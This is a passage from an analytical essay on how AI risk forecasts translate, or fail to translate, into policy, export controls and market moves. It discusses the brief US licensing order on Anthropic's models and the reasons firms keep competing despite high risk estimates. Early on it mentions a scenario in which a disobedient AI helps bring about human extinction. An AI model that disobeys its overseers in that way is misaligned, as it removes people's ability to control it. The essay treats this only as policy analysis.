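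Vance mentioned no decision that the story had led to. Two months later the administration published its AI plan under the title *Winning the Race*. In the story, the race leads to human extinction, but a reader who finds the Chinese rival more believable than the disobedient AI could take the story as a reason to go faster. The interview shows that a scenario can reach people in power, but not that it changed what they did. Policy moved in the opposite direction from the one the scenario's authors wanted.

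Laws have mostly required disclosure. California, New York and the European Union now require developers of the most advanced AI to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. California's law defines these risks by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't depend on an estimate of P(doom). Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has instead encouraged companies to police themselves.

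### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or transferring them to any foreigner anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 that same week. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reports that the company took both Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 offline and said it disagreed with how the government had handled the matter.

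The government didn't publish the order. Anthropic said the order cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The motive must therefore be partly inferred, but the evidence suggests that the models' demonstrated abilities prompted the order. Anthropic had restricted access to an earlier Mythos model in April because of its hacking skills, and EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) links the order to concerns about the models' security capabilities. The order also named two products and came within days of a release. An official acting on a forecast of extinction would have little reason to single out one company, or to worry more about foreign users than American ones.

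Officials must still have forecast that somebody would misuse the models. But that forecast was about a known skill and a familiar kind of attacker, so it was much easier to make than one about superintelligence.

On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) also records the withdrawal of the controls. The episode shows that the American government can take an advanced model off the market in a day without an agreed probability of disaster.

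### A story that moved share prices

Investors reacted even faster to a scenario with no probability attached. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as if in June 2028. In it, AI works so well that companies replace large numbers of office workers, who then stop spending. Unemployment passes 10%, and American shares fall 38% from their peak. Citrini presented this as a scenario, not a prediction.

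On the next trading day the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1%. Some companies named in the story, such as DoorDash and American Express, fell much further. News reports linked the drop to the essay, but investors were also worried about new tariffs, and IBM lost 13% after Anthropic said its AI could modernise old business software.

Share prices can fall that much without any investor believing the story. Suppose a crisis would halve a company's value, and an investor raises their estimate of its probability from 2% to 4%. The fair price falls by 2 percentage points × 50%, or about 1%. Each investor can make that small adjustment on their own, within minutes, and profits if it proves right. A government that raises its estimate of the probability of human extinction from 2% to 4% has no equally small and quick response. The market may have reacted only because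 selling shares is easy, or because a vivid story led some investors to overreact, so its reaction doesn't show that stories persuade people better than numbers do.

### Why the actions look small beside the numbers

The companies themselves cite competition, which can explain why a company would estimate a high risk and still do little about it. Suppose the risk is 25% if two companies race, 24% if only one of them slows down and 15% if both do. Slowing down alone may ruin the company and lowers the risk by only one percentage point, compared with ten if both slow down. A chief executive who believes these numbers should keep going for now but work very hard for an agreement to slow down together.

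Amodei's call for a slower industry and Anthropic's essay on pausing both fit that pattern. The argument is weaker as a defence of everything Anthropic does, because other companies cite Anthropic as a competitor and all of them can make the same argument at once. It also can't explain choices that barely affect a company's competitive position, such as whether a Risk Report gives percentages or says "low".

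Distrust of the estimates explains governments' response better than Anthropic's. An official can reasonably hesitate to restrict an industry on the basis of a figure someone gave when asked on stage. Anthropic concedes that its uncertainty about what its models can do makes a weak public case for industry-wide action. But METR did measure current progress, if only roughly, and companies have kept much of the evidence for such findings secret. Officials who distrust the published numbers could demand to see the private ones. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for them.

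A lack of good options also matters, because nobody yet knows how to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, or how to check reliably that a rival country has paused. These gaps make a perfect response unlikely, but they are a poor reason for small budgets, since more research might fill them. The companies' behaviour suggests that competition matters more than the lack of options, because they keep building the systems for which they say the protections don't exist.

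Other critics think some responses have already gone too far. The June order meets all three of Narayanan and Kapoor's tests for an extraordinary measure, because it restricted foreign users and employees who had done nothing wrong, was based on expected harm, and bypassed Congress. Anthropic, which wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, asked them to do so through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The order cut off customers around the world for 18 days, and the government has not published evidence that would let anyone judge whether the danger justified it.
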